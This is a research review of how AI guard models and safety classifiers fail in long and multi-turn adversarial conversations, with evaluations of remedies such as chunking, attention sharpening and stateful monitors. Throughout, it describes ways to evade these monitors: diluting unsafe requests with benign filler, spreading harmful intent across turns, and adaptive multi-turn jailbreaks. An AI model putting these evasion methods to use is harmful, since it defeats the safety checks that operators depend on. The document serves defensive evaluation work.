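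The documents moved verdicts towards "safe" on both harmful and harmless requests, which suggests another cause. On the harmless requests, which She and colleagues took from test sets designed to provoke false alarms, only 33% of the changes made a correct verdict wrong, and most of the rest removed a false alarm. Guards may have learned to associate encyclopaedic prose with safe content, or they may default to "safe" when the input becomes complicated. She and colleagues consider both explanations but cannot distinguish between them with their data.

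*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests the effect of the filler's content more directly, again with a prompt-injection detector. When 600 characters of coherent, harmless text surrounded a fixed instruction, the detector's average attack probability was 0.007. With the same amount of meaningless padding, it was 0.600. The length and the instruction's share of the text were identical in both cases, so the difference must come from the filler's content. Chen and colleagues' repeated samples contain no harmless prose, so part of the 33 points they attribute to dilution may come from the harmless content of the Wikipedia text.

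### From attention to the verdict

Chen and colleagues looked inside six of the guards to find out how filler changes the decision. A guard model produces its verdict at the last token of the input, where it combines information from earlier tokens using attention weights. These weights add up to 1, so weight given to filler is not available for the unsafe passage.

In the standard form of attention, called softmax, a token with raw score s receives a weight proportional to e^s. Suppose an unsafe passage has k tokens, the filler has n tokens, and each token of the passage scores Δ higher than each token of filler. The passage then receives this share of the attention:

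k·e^Δ / (k·e^Δ + n)

*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that the gap Δ needed to hold a given share rises with the logarithm of the length n. If the filler grows 100-fold, Δ has to rise by ln 100, or about 4.6, to keep the share from shrinking. Training on short text doesn't require a guard to learn gaps that large.

The measurements fit this account. As the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, attention on the unsafe passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level in the six guards, while attention on the filler rose. Because the text grew 128-fold, the passage's share of the words fell much more than the attention on it did, so the guards were still picking it out to some extent. In the control set with repeated samples, attention on the unsafe text was higher at the longest length than at the shortest.

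The guard then computes a raw score for each possible answer. The "unsafe" score minus the "safe" score gives a margin like the one in the theoretical example, and the verdict is "unsafe" when the margin is above zero. With harmless filler, the average margin shrank in all six guards, and in several of them the margins of many unsafe samples ended up below zero. With repeated samples, the margins did not generally shrink. The 18-point fall in recall on the repeated samples may therefore come mainly from guards outside this group of six.

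Attention, margin and recall all fall as the text gets longer, so they would correlate even if none of them affected the others. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which remove the part that length explains, across 48 combinations of guard and length. The results were 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall. The researchers describe this as consistent with the proposed chain, not as proof of causation. The correlation between margin and recall is high almost by definition, because the sign of the margin is the verdict. The calculation also does not remove differences between guards, so a guard that has both high attention and large margins for some unrelated reason would raise the correlations.

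Interventions give stronger evidence about cause. In texts of roughly 8,000 to 32,000 words, the researchers hid everything except the unsafe passage and the guard's own instructions. Recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they left an equal amount of filler visible instead of the passage, the rate of "unsafe" verdicts dropped to 24.0%, so the improvement did not come just from having less to read. This shows that the filler causes many of the misses, but not how, because hiding it removes both its reassuring content and the attention it draws. Because the guards still flagged almost a quarter of these texts with the unsafe passage hidden, some of the flags that count as recall in long texts may have nothing to do with that passage.

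The second intervention changed the model's attention. A language model computes many sets of attention weights in parallel, each in a component called a head. Chen and colleagues selected the 5% of heads that most consistently favoured the unsafe passage over filler at every length. Multiplying those heads' weights on the passage by 2, 4 and 8 raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. The same change to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect, so attention in the selected heads does influence the verdict. But hiding the filler raised recall by 22 points, so most of the filler's effect probably comes through other heads or some other mechanism.

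### Splitting the text or sharpening attention

If dilution is the main problem, an operator can reduce it by splitting the text. In chunked detection, the guard judges each piece of 64 to 512 words separately, and the whole text counts as unsafe if the guard flags any piece. Chen and colleagues also tested attention-head sharpening, which divides the raw scores in the selected heads by a number below 1. This widens the gap Δ, so the tokens that already score highest receive more of the attention. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) had proposed a similar adjustment for language models in general. Neither remedy requires new training.

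Chen and colleagues tuned the chunk size or the degree of sharpening separately for each text length, and separately for prompts and replies. They also kept every "unsafe" verdict that the guard had given on the full text. Over five test sets of long texts, chunking improved the main score (F1 or recall, depending on the set) by 21.8 points on average, and sharpening improved it by 12.6. On LongGuard's own test set, the guards' average F1 fell from 82.7 at 256 words to 40.2 at 32,768 without either method, and from 85.0 to 79.4 with chunking. Two NVIDIA guards gained 40 points from chunking, while PolyGuard, which was already fairly robust, gained nothing.

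At the longest length, chunking made the guards process 2.9 times as many tokens as a single call, and sharpening made them process 1.8 times as many. Sharpening also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which customers of a closed service do not have. The bigger drawback of chunking is false alarms, because every extra chunk is another chance for one. The table shows the share of safe texts that the six guards flagged when the chunk size was the same for every text, with the number of chunks in brackets.

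| Words in the text | 64-word chunks | 512-word chunks |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 21.8% (4) | 14.2% (1) |
| 4,096 | 44.3% (64) | 22.2% (8) |
| 32,768 | 75.5% (512) | 34.9% (64) |

The false-alarm rates start high because many of the safe samples come from test sets of borderline requests, and then rise because of the filler. With 64-word chunks, each additional chunk adds roughly a 0.2% chance of a false alarm, and these chances accumulate over 500 chunks. The same thing happens when a classifier checks every message in a conversation. The researchers had already removed every Wikipedia passage that their filtering guards flagged, so ordinary text could produce more false alarms.

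Choosing the chunk size by length avoids the worst of these rates, but chunking still raised the overall false-alarm rate on LongGuard's test set from 16.9% to 29.4%. Sharpening raised it to 21.9%. F1 makes these increases look small because 58% of the samples are unsafe. But on one of two sets of lengthened model replies, chunking left the false-alarm rate about the same, and sharpening lowered it on both.

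Adjusting the threshold for text length can recover much of the accuracy lost to chunking, at least for some classifiers. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tests a prompt-injection detector that scores short overlapping windows and uses the highest score. At a fixed threshold, the detector flagged every harmless document of 2,000 words. Yet at each length tested, there was a threshold at which it caught at least 95% of the attacks with no false alarms among 500 harmless documents. Harmless documents scored higher as they got longer, but the attacks remained detectable, so a new threshold could correct the drift. *LongPIBench* (2026), however, compares detectors and finds none with a good balance between misses and false alarms at any segment size. Larger segments generally led to more misses, and smaller ones to more false alarms.

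### How well filler stands in for dialogue

Wikipedia articles are an odd substitute for a conversation, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test on six guards with other kinds of filler.

| Filler | Unsafe recall at 256 words | Unsafe recall at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| Real chatbot conversations | 68.7% | 27.3% |
| Computer code | 83.7% | 49.0% |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7% | 38.7% |

Each figure rests on only about 50 unsafe samples, so the differences between the fillers are uncertain. The drops of 33 to 41 points are too large to be due to chance, and they show that the problem is not limited to English encyclopaedia prose. But the conversations in this test are still filler, taken from other people and unrelated to the unsafe message placed among them.

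Some real dialogues resemble this arrangement, as when a user chats about ordinary things for half an hour and then makes one unsafe request. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) describes a formula for scoring whole conversations that missed 54 of 588 attacks, 15 of them because harmless opening turns had diluted the score. The formula matches patterns in the text and doesn't use attention, so dilution can also come from how a system adds up evidence.

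In other dialogues, such as scams, the evidence grows with the conversation because the scammer works towards a goal over many messages. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) evaluates a detector on 278 conversations. The scams had a median of 14 turns and the harmless conversations 8. The detector caught 96.3% of the scams that lasted eight turns or fewer and 98.3% of those between 4 and 32 turns. It also keeps a running summary, which may protect it from dilution. These results show that length need not lower recall, although they come from recorded conversations in which nobody adapted to the detector.

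The position of the unsafe message also matters. In LongGuard, the guards detected unsafe prompts more easily at the start or end of the text than in the middle, with a difference of 31 points at 16,384 words. That would make an unsafe message easier to detect if it is the user's newest than if it came earlier in the dialogue. However, at 32,768 words, recall for prompts at the very end dropped from 55% to 31%, and for replies the start was the best position at every length. Ghorbanpour and Fraser also found detection easiest at the start, but hardest at the end. An operator therefore can't assume that a guard will judge the latest message well just because it comes last.

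Filler also leaves the unsafe message unchanged. In LongGuard, the message is a complete sample from an existing test set and would be just as recognisable on its own, which is why chunking works so well there. In a hostile dialogue, a chunk may contain a request that looks innocent without the earlier answer it refers to. None of these experiments includes a user who builds trust or rephrases requests the system refused.

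The loss in adversarial conversations could therefore be smaller or larger than the 50 points measured in LongGuard. Many dialogues are far shorter than 32,768 words, and at 1,024 words the average loss was only 12 points. But a short dialogue with a persistent user can contain messages much harder to recognise than any in the test sets from which Chen and colleagues drew their samples.

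## Experiments that follow a classifier through a hostile dialogue

To measure how a classifier drifts under attack, researchers need hostile dialogues, a correct label for every turn and the classifier's output at every turn. Few studies have all three, and *MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) comes closest. Sheoran and Hao had a language model attack a medical chatbot for four turns and recorded how a classifier labelled each of the user's messages.

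### Four turns against a medical classifier

The dialogues begin with questions from PatientSafetyBench, a set of 466 risky questions that patients might ask a chatbot. The questions fall into five categories: harmful medical advice, misdiagnosis, unlicensed practice (such as asking what dose of a prescription drug to take), health misinformation and discrimination. The classifier is a language model prompted to look for the intent behind each message, disregard the framing, and assign the message to one of these categories or label it benign.

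Sheoran and Hao first tested two such classifiers on single messages. They used 464 of the harmful questions (the other two failed in preprocessing) and 100 safe prompts from XSTest that superficially resemble unsafe ones. A miss is a harmful message that the classifier labels benign.

| Classifier | Accuracy over six labels | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.3% | 5.4% | 45% |
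| Claude Sonnet | 93.3% | 0.9% | 16% |

In the four-turn test, the user's first message is the original question. The attacker, GPT-4o-mini, writes each of the other three after reading the conversation so far. Sheoran and Hao report that they tested only the GPT-4.1-mini classifier in these dialogues, and that it also read the full history at every turn.

| Verdict on the user's message | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
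|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 95.5% | 62.4% | 52.8% | 48.5% |
| Wrong harmful category | 3.7% | 30.5% | 44.6% | 50.0% |
| Benign (a miss) | 0.9% | 7.1% | 2.6% | 1.5% |

Accuracy fell by almost half, but at turn 4 the classifier still labelled 98.5% of the messages as harmful in some way. Whether it remained reliable depends on how the operator uses its labels. For an operator who blocks every flagged message, only the bottom row matters, and there the classifier was nearly as good at turn 4 as at turn 1. An operator who sends drug questions to a pharmacist and discrimination to a moderator would have sent half the messages to the wrong person by turn 4.

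Even on the binary view, misses rose at turn 2 from about 4 in 464 messages to about 33, then fell again. Averaging over four turns obscures this rise, and a single miss at turn 2 may be enough for an attack to succeed.

The attacker adapted to the chatbot's replies but never saw the classifier's verdicts, which had no effect on these conversations. An attacker whose messages were blocked would learn from the blocks, so miss rates could be higher in real use. The chatbot's results suggest that adaptation can make attacks much more successful. It gave unsafe replies at turn 4 in 58.6% of conversations when the hostile messages were fixed in advance, 59.7% when the attacker reworded them but kept to a set order of approaches, and 78.8% when the attacker chose its approach freely. Sheoran and Hao report no classifier results for the two weaker attacks, so we can't tell how much of the drift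 in category accuracy comes from the attacker's choices and how much would occur in any four-turn dialogue.

### Two baselines for one classifier

The GPT classifier was 82.3% accurate in the single-message test and 95.5% accurate at turn 1 of the four-turn test, when it had no conversation history. Part of the gap arises because the single-message test includes 100 safe prompts, of which the classifier labelled only 55 correctly, while the four-turn test has no safe messages.

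That explains only part of the gap. On the harmful questions alone, the category results in the single-message test work out at 88.1% accuracy, still about 7 points below the 95.5% at turn 1. The miss rate also differs, at 5.4% in the single-message test and 0.9% at turn 1, although the questions should be the same. Sheoran and Hao don't explain the difference. The turn 1 figures are much closer to the Claude classifier's results on the harmful questions, which work out at 95.3% accuracy with 0.9% missed. This may be a coincidence, or the two tests may have used different instructions or different classifiers. The safest comparison is therefore between turns of the same test.

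How well the clean score appears to predict later misses depends on the baseline. If the clean miss rate is 5.4%, it was a fair forecast of the later rates, which ranged from 1.5% to 7.1%. If it is 0.9%, misses at turn 2 were eight times as common as on clean inputs. In either case, the clean accuracy over six labels did not predict that category accuracy would fall below 50%.

This test also cannot show whether classifiers with better clean scores are more reliable in adversarial conversations. Measuring that correlation would require many classifiers, and Sheoran and Hao followed only one. They report that it had the worse clean score.

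### Categories that change during the conversation

A label counted as correct if it matched the category of the original question, but the attacker could change the subject. If a question about vaccine myths had become a request for a drug dose by turn 4, "unlicensed practice" would be the right label for the new message but would count as an error.

In about two thirds of the category confusions, the classifier chose unlicensed practice, and Sheoran and Hao note that the messages increasingly resembled prescription requests. They conclude that the classifier still detects risk but no longer identifies the right category. The errors fit equally well with a classifier that labels the current message correctly while the answer key keeps the category from turn 1. About half of the attacker's second messages merely restated the request, which probably left the category unchanged. Changes of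 subject in the other half could explain all of the 30.5% confusion at turn 2, or very little of it. Finding out would require relabeling the messages.

The miss rate depends on the same assumption, because an automated attacker can stop being hostile. The attacker in *ADVERSA* (2026) was trained on single hostile prompts, and its messages became more cooperative in tone as the conversation accumulated more of the chatbot's polite text. The researchers cut the maximum conversation length from 30 turns to 10 to limit this. If a harmless message is still labeled "harmful", a classifier that correctly lets it through is counted as having missed an attack.

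Sheoran and Hao had a more obvious version of the problem when they used Claude Sonnet as the attacker. By turn 4, Claude Sonnet refused to write a hostile message in 54% of conversations, and the software passed its refusals to the chatbot as if a user had typed them. GPT-4o-mini never refused in 1,398 turns, so this fault should not affect the classifier's results.

Labelling every turn separately would allow the correct label to change as the conversation does, though it takes far more work than copying one label across four turns. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), annotators judged the risk at each turn of a simulated therapy conversation based on everything up to that point.

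### Harmless dialogues and the cost of zero misses

Every dialogue in the four-turn test was hostile, so a classifier that labeled everything harmful would have had a miss rate of zero at every turn. A low miss rate is therefore weak evidence of reliability without a false-alarm rate from harmless dialogues of the same length. The GPT classifier flagged 45% of the safe single prompts. Those prompts resemble unsafe ones, so its false-alarm rate for ordinary patients could be lower, but a long conversation history could raise it.

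Qiu and Li (2026) did include harmless dialogues in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, and one of their detectors failed in exactly this way. They compared two detectors built on the same encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers. One is a conventional trained classifier. The other, which they propose, groups the training examples into clusters and gives a new text the label of the nearest cluster, harmful or harmless.

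The test set has 896 conversations, 568 of them harmful. Each exists in two forms, as one complete prompt and as a series of user messages. Qiu and Li chose each detector's threshold using complete prompts from a separate validation set. They then replayed the test conversations turn by turn at the same threshold, giving the detector all the user's messages so far at each turn. A conversation counted as flagged if the detector flagged it at any turn.

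| Detector and test | Accuracy | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier, complete prompts | 95.3% | 1.2% | 10.7% |
| Cluster detector, complete prompts | 89.7% | 9.9% | 11.0% |
| Trained classifier, turn by turn | 63.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Cluster detector, turn by turn | 89.3% | 4.2% | 22.0% |

The detector with the better clean score flagged every conversation. Its 63.4% accuracy therefore equals the share of conversations that were harmful. If the test had contained only harmful conversations, the detector would have scored 100%.

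Independent false alarms can't account for this, because at 10.7% per turn they would flag only about 90% of harmless conversations even after twenty turns. The classifier must have scored partial conversations systematically higher than the complete prompts used to set the threshold. Qiu and Li don't report AUROC for the replay, so it's unclear whether a higher threshold would have fixed the problem or whether harmful and harmless conversations had become hard to separate.

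Results from other stages of the encoder's training suggest that the threshold was responsible. At one stage, the same kind of classifier was 93.9% accurate on complete prompts, and in the replay it missed 1.9% of harmful conversations and flagged 30.5% of harmless ones. The cluster detector also flagged everything at the earliest stage, when its threshold was 0.25. By the last stage, the threshold chosen using the validation data was 0.60. Small changes in training determined whether either detector was usable, while their clean accuracy stayed between 88% and 96%.

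In the six stages that Qiu and Li report, the detector with the better clean score did worse in the replay four times, better once, and tied once, when both detectors flagged everything. The clean ranking predicted the replay results poorly here, but the six stages come from one training run on one dataset and aren't independent trials. The attacks were also fixed in advance.

With the full user history, the cluster detector flagged none of the 168 completely benign conversations but 45% of the 160 that used harmful-sounding words for a benign purpose. A test's overall false-alarm rate for long dialogues will therefore depend heavily on how many conversations of the second type it contains.

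Other detectors do far better on ordinary traffic. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports false alarms on about 1,000 real chatbot sessions with 2 to 16 user turns, after a keyword filter had removed known unsafe ones. Two detectors flagged none of the remaining sessions. A third flagged 11.6% when the researchers set its threshold to catch 90% of the dialogues in one version of their hostile test set. Setting the threshold the same way on a paraphrased version raised the false alarm rate to 20.0%.

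### Safety tags from a drifting classifier

A classifier that confuses categories may still be useful, and Sheoran and Hao tested using its labels to guide a chatbot. Whenever the classifier chose a harmful category, their software added a tag to the user's message before the chatbot received it. The tag named the category and the behaviour expected of the chatbot.

| Unsafe replies | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
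|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tags | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| With tags | 17.2% | 46.1% | 29.0% | 26.6% |

The tags prevented about two thirds of the unsafe replies at turn 4, even though fewer than half of the classifier's categories matched the original ones. Sheoran and Hao suggest that even a tag with the wrong category gives some protection, which is plausible because the tag still warns the chatbot of a risk.

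The improvement may have little to do with the classifier, however. If the classifier performed as it had in the drift test, it flagged at least 93% of the hostile messages at every turn, so nearly all of them carried the warning. Putting the same warning on every message would need no classifier and might have worked just as well against these attacks, but Sheoran and Hao report no such control run. A classifier could improve on a blanket warning by leaving harmless messages untagged, but this one would have tagged nearly half of the safe XSTest prompts. The researchers call the false alarms the main obstacle to deployment.

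Better recall would also do little to reduce the remaining harm. If the classifier missed 1.5% of messages at turn 4, as in the drift test, then at least 25 of the 26.6 points came from conversations in which the chatbot had received a tag and answered unsafely anyway. These figures rely on GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the attacks and judged each reply from the current exchange alone.

### Single probes and four-turn chains

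*Alignment Is Local* (An, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies a guardrail for agents that operate a phone through its screen. The guardrail is a one-line instruction to refuse risky operations. It isn't a classifier, but it could weaken over several turns in the same way. To test this, the researchers ran single requests and four-turn dialogues, each with and without the guardrail.

They wrote 172 independent probes and 86 chains of four messages for 43 harmful tasks. The messages in each chain gradually advance the same aim. The table gives the attack success rate after humans reviewed every verdict.

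| Agent | Guardrail, probes | Guardrail, chains | No guardrail, probes | No guardrail, chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.8% | 44.2% | 33.7% | 53.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.5% | 34.9% | 40.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 37.2% | 58.1% | 76.7% | 79.1% |

With the guardrail in place, attacks succeeded 20 to 21 points more often in four-turn chains than in single probes on all three agents. Success without the guardrail rose by similar amounts on Claude and GPT, 19.8 and 22.7 points, so the increase on those agents doesn't show that the guardrail becomes less effective over a conversation. The guardrail cut attack success on Claude by about 10 points with probes and 9 with chains, and on GPT by about 26 and 28. The only large drop in its effect was on Qwen, from 39.5 points to 21, but that comparison is uncertain because Qwen's unguarded rate was already so high that it had little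 room to rise. An and colleagues acknowledge both points.

A chain also gives the attacker more opportunities than a probe does. If one guarded probe succeeds against GPT-5.6 Sol 14.5% of the time, at least one of four independent attempts would succeed 47% of the time, above the observed 34.9%. The same calculation gives 66% for Claude and 84% for Qwen, also above the observed rates. This check is rough because the messages in a chain build on each other and aren't four full attempts, but it shows that success per conversation can rise by 20 points without any loss of protection per message. The operator faces the higher risk either way, but a guardrail that weakens with history needs repair, whereas a limit on attempts may be the remedy if the guardrail only faces more of them.

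Success also varied with how the attacker phrased the request. With the guardrail, requests with a concealed aim succeeded more often than explicit ones on every agent, by 3.5 to 9.3 points. Without it, explicit requests succeeded more often on two of the three agents. This would make sense if the guardrail instruction mainly helps an agent react to openly stated harm. But the evidence is thin, because 3.5 points is only three probes out of 86.

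### When the evidence arrives late

In the medical dialogues, the first message was already recognisably harmful, so the classifier started near its best. Many hostile dialogues begin innocently, and a classifier can improve on these as evidence accumulates. In *PsychoPass* (2026), Llama Guard 4's recall rose from 4% with two turns visible to 24% with six. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that combines evidence across turns. The monitor's F1 did not fall in the longest group of dialogues on any of the test sets, but its designers ran that test themselves, and the longest group starts at only five turns.

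If the evidence arrives late, the turn at which a classifier first reacts matters as much as whether it reacts at all. In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured both for ten detectors, including their own, on 210 hostile conversations with a median length of seven turns. Their detector first raised a flag at turn 4.2 on average and caught 83% of the conversations. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard reacted sooner, at turn 3.1, but caught only 36%. The average seems to cover only the conversations a detector caught, so a detector that catches only the obvious cases will look fast. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught 11%, at turn 8 on average, by which time many of the conversations were over.

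Albrethsen and colleagues gave four models, including general language models and guard models, either the whole conversation or just the last five turns. None had a higher F1 with the whole conversation, and Llama Guard 4 fell from 0.51 with the last five turns to 0.42 with all of them. The researchers attribute this to dilution by harmless turns.

Studies of much longer dialogues tend to use the classifier to measure the safety of chat models. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) ran conversations of up to 101 messages, counting both sides, between a persistent automated user and each of three chat models. Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply. The share labelled safe fell from 85–100% at the first reply to 15–44% at the last.

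Salmani and Lewis attribute the fall to the chat models, which probably account for most of it. But they did not check the classifier's errors at any depth in the dialogue. If by the end it wrongly flagged 30% of safe replies and missed no unsafe ones, a reported safe share of 44% would mean a true share of 63%. If it instead missed unsafe replies without flagging safe ones, the true share would be lower than reported.

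The same uncertainty affects their finding that the automated user's messages became safer over time while the chat model's replies kept getting worse. They point out that Llama Guard may have labeled messages safe that still pursued the harmful aim indirectly. If so, part of the apparent change in the user's messages is a rise in the classifier's miss rate. Human labels for a sample of messages at several points in the conversation would distinguish the two, and would also directly measure drift over a hundred messages.

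## Experiments comparing message-level and conversation-level classifiers

Human labels for single messages would show how a classifier drifts, but they can miss harm that exists only in the conversation as a whole. A user can spread a harmful request over several turns so that each message is acceptable alone, which researchers call distributed intent. Even a perfect score on single messages doesn't measure whether a classifier can detect it.

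### When no single message breaks the rule

Suppose a chatbot in a word game holds a secret seven-letter word. It may reveal any single letter but must not give away the word. A player asks for the seven letters one at a time. The rule allows each request, so a message-level classifier that applies it perfectly lets all seven through, and the player learns the word.

Better accuracy on single messages can't help a message-level classifier distinguish identical messages from different conversations. Suppose one player asks for the letters of a word one message at a time, ending with the seventh, and another player asks only for the seventh letter. Their final messages are identical, but only the first player completes the word. A message-level classifier gives both messages the same score, so its AUROC for telling them apart is 0.5, however well it performs on clean inputs.

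Combining the scores doesn't help either. A third player who asks for the first letter seven times also sends seven allowed messages, so the maximum, average and total scores are the same as for the player who gets the word. To tell the two players apart, a classifier needs a record of which letters the chatbot has revealed. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites an analysis with a similar conclusion, that averaging the risk of each turn into one number is insufficient by construction.

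*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* calls this failure Conversational Risk Accumulation and defines it by three conditions: the conversation violates the policy, every turn scores below the threshold of a classifier that reads it alone, and some function of the history would score above a separate threshold. A conversation can meet the second condition for a weak classifier but not for a better one, so a study of distributed intent should report how a good message-level classifier scored the individual turns.

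The problem also occurs with images. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) examines image stories in which harmful intent is spread across the panels. It recommends that providers keep all of a user's inputs in order and judge their combined meaning before generating the next image.

### Ways to combine turns

The simplest way to judge a conversation with a message-level classifier is to use the highest score of any turn. This works if one message reveals the request, but it fails in the word game. It also makes a false alarm more likely as the conversation gets longer.

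A windowed classifier takes the last few turns together as input. When the player's seventh request arrives, a five-turn window no longer includes the first two.

A running state is a record that the software updates after every turn, such as a list of the letters revealed so far. It can hold information from any earlier turn, but only the kinds determined by its designers or its training.

Compression rewrites the conversation as a shorter text. If it keeps only the user's messages, and the player has only typed "next" seven times, the classifier receives seven copies of "next" and none of the letters.

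A user who opens a new conversation for each letter defeats all of these methods, because each one judges a single conversation.

### A running state against the highest single turn

The Conversational Risk Accumulation framework computes three signals at every turn. The first, drift, measures how far the topic has moved from the opening, as 1 − cos(e₀, eₜ), where e₀ and eₜ are vectors that represent the meaning of the opening and of the current turn. The second adds up the sensitive facts that the chatbot has disclosed about each person or organisation. The third tracks whether the chatbot is refusing less often. A small neural network, CRA-Net, uses these signals and five other measurements, such as reply length and turn number, to update a running state each turn.

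The researchers built a benchmark of 1,200 artificial conversations, each with eight user turns. Half are harmful and half are harmless conversations on matching topics. They trained CRA-Net on 720, chose thresholds on 240 and tested on the remaining 240. The table gives the AUROC for the whole test set and for each of its three attack types.

| Detector | All | Split requests | Worn-down refusals | Collected personal facts |
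|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest drift in any turn | 0.553 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Drift over a sliding window | 0.538 | 0.989 | 0.823 | 0.000 |
| Weighted sum of the three signals | 0.598 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.159 |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole transcript | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

At the threshold meant to catch 90% of the attacks, CRA-Net flagged 0.8% of the harmless conversations and the highest-drift detector flagged 66.7%.

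The gap between 0.993 and 0.553 is not strong evidence for judging whole conversations, because the lower figure comes from a drift detector rather than a safety classifier. Drift measures a change of topic, which is harmless in most conversations. The 0.553 also averages very different results. The detector was almost perfect on two types of attack, but on the third, every harmless conversation had a higher peak drift than every harmful one. How well an ordinary message-level safety classifier would do on this benchmark is unknown.

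The benchmark does give useful evidence about ordinary guard models that read the whole transcript. On a later version with five types of attack, a small Llama Guard 3 scored 0.996 and a small Qwen3Guard 0.992, though neither was trained on the benchmark. CRA-Net's specialised design therefore wasn't necessary for high accuracy here. Its advantages are low compute use and earlier warnings. On the original benchmark, it first flagged harmful conversations an average of 1.8 turns before the end, while the researchers scored the guards only on complete transcripts.

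Much of CRA-Net's score also came from the wording of the benchmark. The original conversations use 75 templates, and one user message appears 200 times. When the researchers had a language model paraphrase the templates, CRA-Net's AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.829. For split requests it fell from 0.959 to 0.417, which is worse than guessing.

New types of attack caused even larger failures. The researchers trained CRA-Net on two of the three original types and tested it on the third. Its AUROC was 1.000 when the third type was worn-down refusals, 0.447 when it was split requests and 0.000 when it was collected personal facts. On the larger paraphrased benchmark, the researchers trained it on four types and tested it on the one left out, and the average AUROC was 0.628. A classifier can retain the whole history in its running state and still fail because it has learned the wrong signs of harm.

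### Conversation length as a giveaway

Harmful and harmless conversations in a test set often differ in length, so a detector can score well by counting turns. CoSafe, a public set of 1,800 conversations, is an extreme case. All 750 of its gradual attacks have three user turns, and the other 1,050 conversations have one. Turn count alone separates the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000, while GPT-4o-mini, which reads the text, scores 0.659. Many of the one-turn conversations are direct attacks, which a model that judges content should also flag.

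The weighted sum of the three risk signals had an AUROC of 0.9999 on CoSafe. The researchers then compared the same gradual attacks with 132 ordinary chats that also had three user turns, and the AUROC dropped to 0.083. The ordinary chats changed topic more than the attacks, so they had higher drift.

Length had a similarly large effect in *PsychoPass*. The researchers had a language model carry out 7,525 gradually escalating attacks of up to eight turns each on four chat models, and 69.6% succeeded. They converted each message into a list of numbers, so that each conversation became a path through a space with thousands of dimensions, and trained simple classifiers to predict from the path whether the attack had succeeded.

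These classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991. The software ended each attack as soon as it succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while failed attacks always used all eight turns. Removing the turn count from the inputs left the AUROC at 0.991, because the total length of the path also grows with every message. To control for length, the researchers kept only conversations with at least six turns and cut each one to its first six. The average AUROC then fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, depending on the type of classifier and the method of converting text to numbers.

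They also estimated how much of the original result came from length. If the scores of successful and failed attacks follow normal distributions with the same spread, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where d is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.991 corresponds to d = 3.35, and 0.70 to d = 0.74. If length and shape contribute independently, their squared distances add up. Shape then accounts for 0.74²/3.35², or about 5% of the squared distance, and length for the other 95%.

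This split is approximate because the two AUROCs come from different sets of conversations. Matching on length kept nearly all the failed attacks but only about one in eight of the successful ones, those that took six turns or more. The shape of the path could be more or less informative for attacks that succeed in fewer turns.

The Conversational Risk Accumulation benchmark avoids the turn-count problem because all its conversations have eight user turns, but reply length, one of CRA-Net's inputs, could still differ. The researchers also added a training penalty for storing the turn number. Without this penalty, AUROC on the original test fell from 0.993 to 0.881, and false alarms rose from 0.8% to 45%.

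That drop doesn't measure how much the detector relied on length. A detector exploiting length should score higher without the penalty, and turn count can't separate the two groups in this test. The effect also reversed on the paraphrased conversations, where the AUROC was 0.829 with the penalty and 0.931 without it. The penalty probably changed what the network learned in ways mostly unrelated to length.

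### Predicting success and detecting harm

In *PsychoPass*, the researchers compared their path classifier with Llama Guard 4 on the length-matched conversations, and repeated the comparison with fewer turns visible.

| Turns visible | AUROC, path classifier | AUROC, Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.697 | 0.575 |
| 5 | 0.668 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 0.648 | 0.494 |
| 3 | 0.630 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.609 | 0.488 |

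The path classifier is better at every length, but the task favours it. Every conversation in the test is an attack, and the AUROC measures how well a detector separates attacks that will succeed from attacks that will fail, which is what the researchers trained the path classifier to do. Meta built Llama Guard to label unsafe content. An operator would usually welcome a flag on a failed attack, but this test counts it as an error. Llama Guard's near-chance AUROC on short prefixes shows that it can't forecast which attacks will succeed. Because the test includes no ordinary conversations, it doesn't measure whether Llama Guard can distinguish them from attacks.

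The precision and recall figures imply that Llama Guard flagged about 12% of the attack conversations when six turns were visible and about 6% when two were. Both shares are low, but the visible turns were not labeled separately, so it's unclear how many of them contained anything unsafe.

With six turns visible, the path classifier caught 72% of the successful attacks but also flagged about 43% of the failed ones. Its false-alarm rate on ordinary users is unknown because the test has no harmless conversations. The CoSafe result is a reason for caution, since ordinary users also move from topic to topic, and the path describes movement rather than content. All the attacks followed one general strategy, so the same signal may not appear in attacks that use a different one.

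### Blocking the reply that completes the harm

An operator can look for the point at which the user would have enough information to cause harm, instead of scoring the conversation as a whole. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) propose a monitor of this kind, called TurnGate, which reads the history together with the reply that the chat model is about to give. According to the abstract, the aim is to find the earliest turn at which delivering that reply would make the whole interaction sufficient for a harmful action. In the word game, TurnGate should allow six letters and block the seventh.

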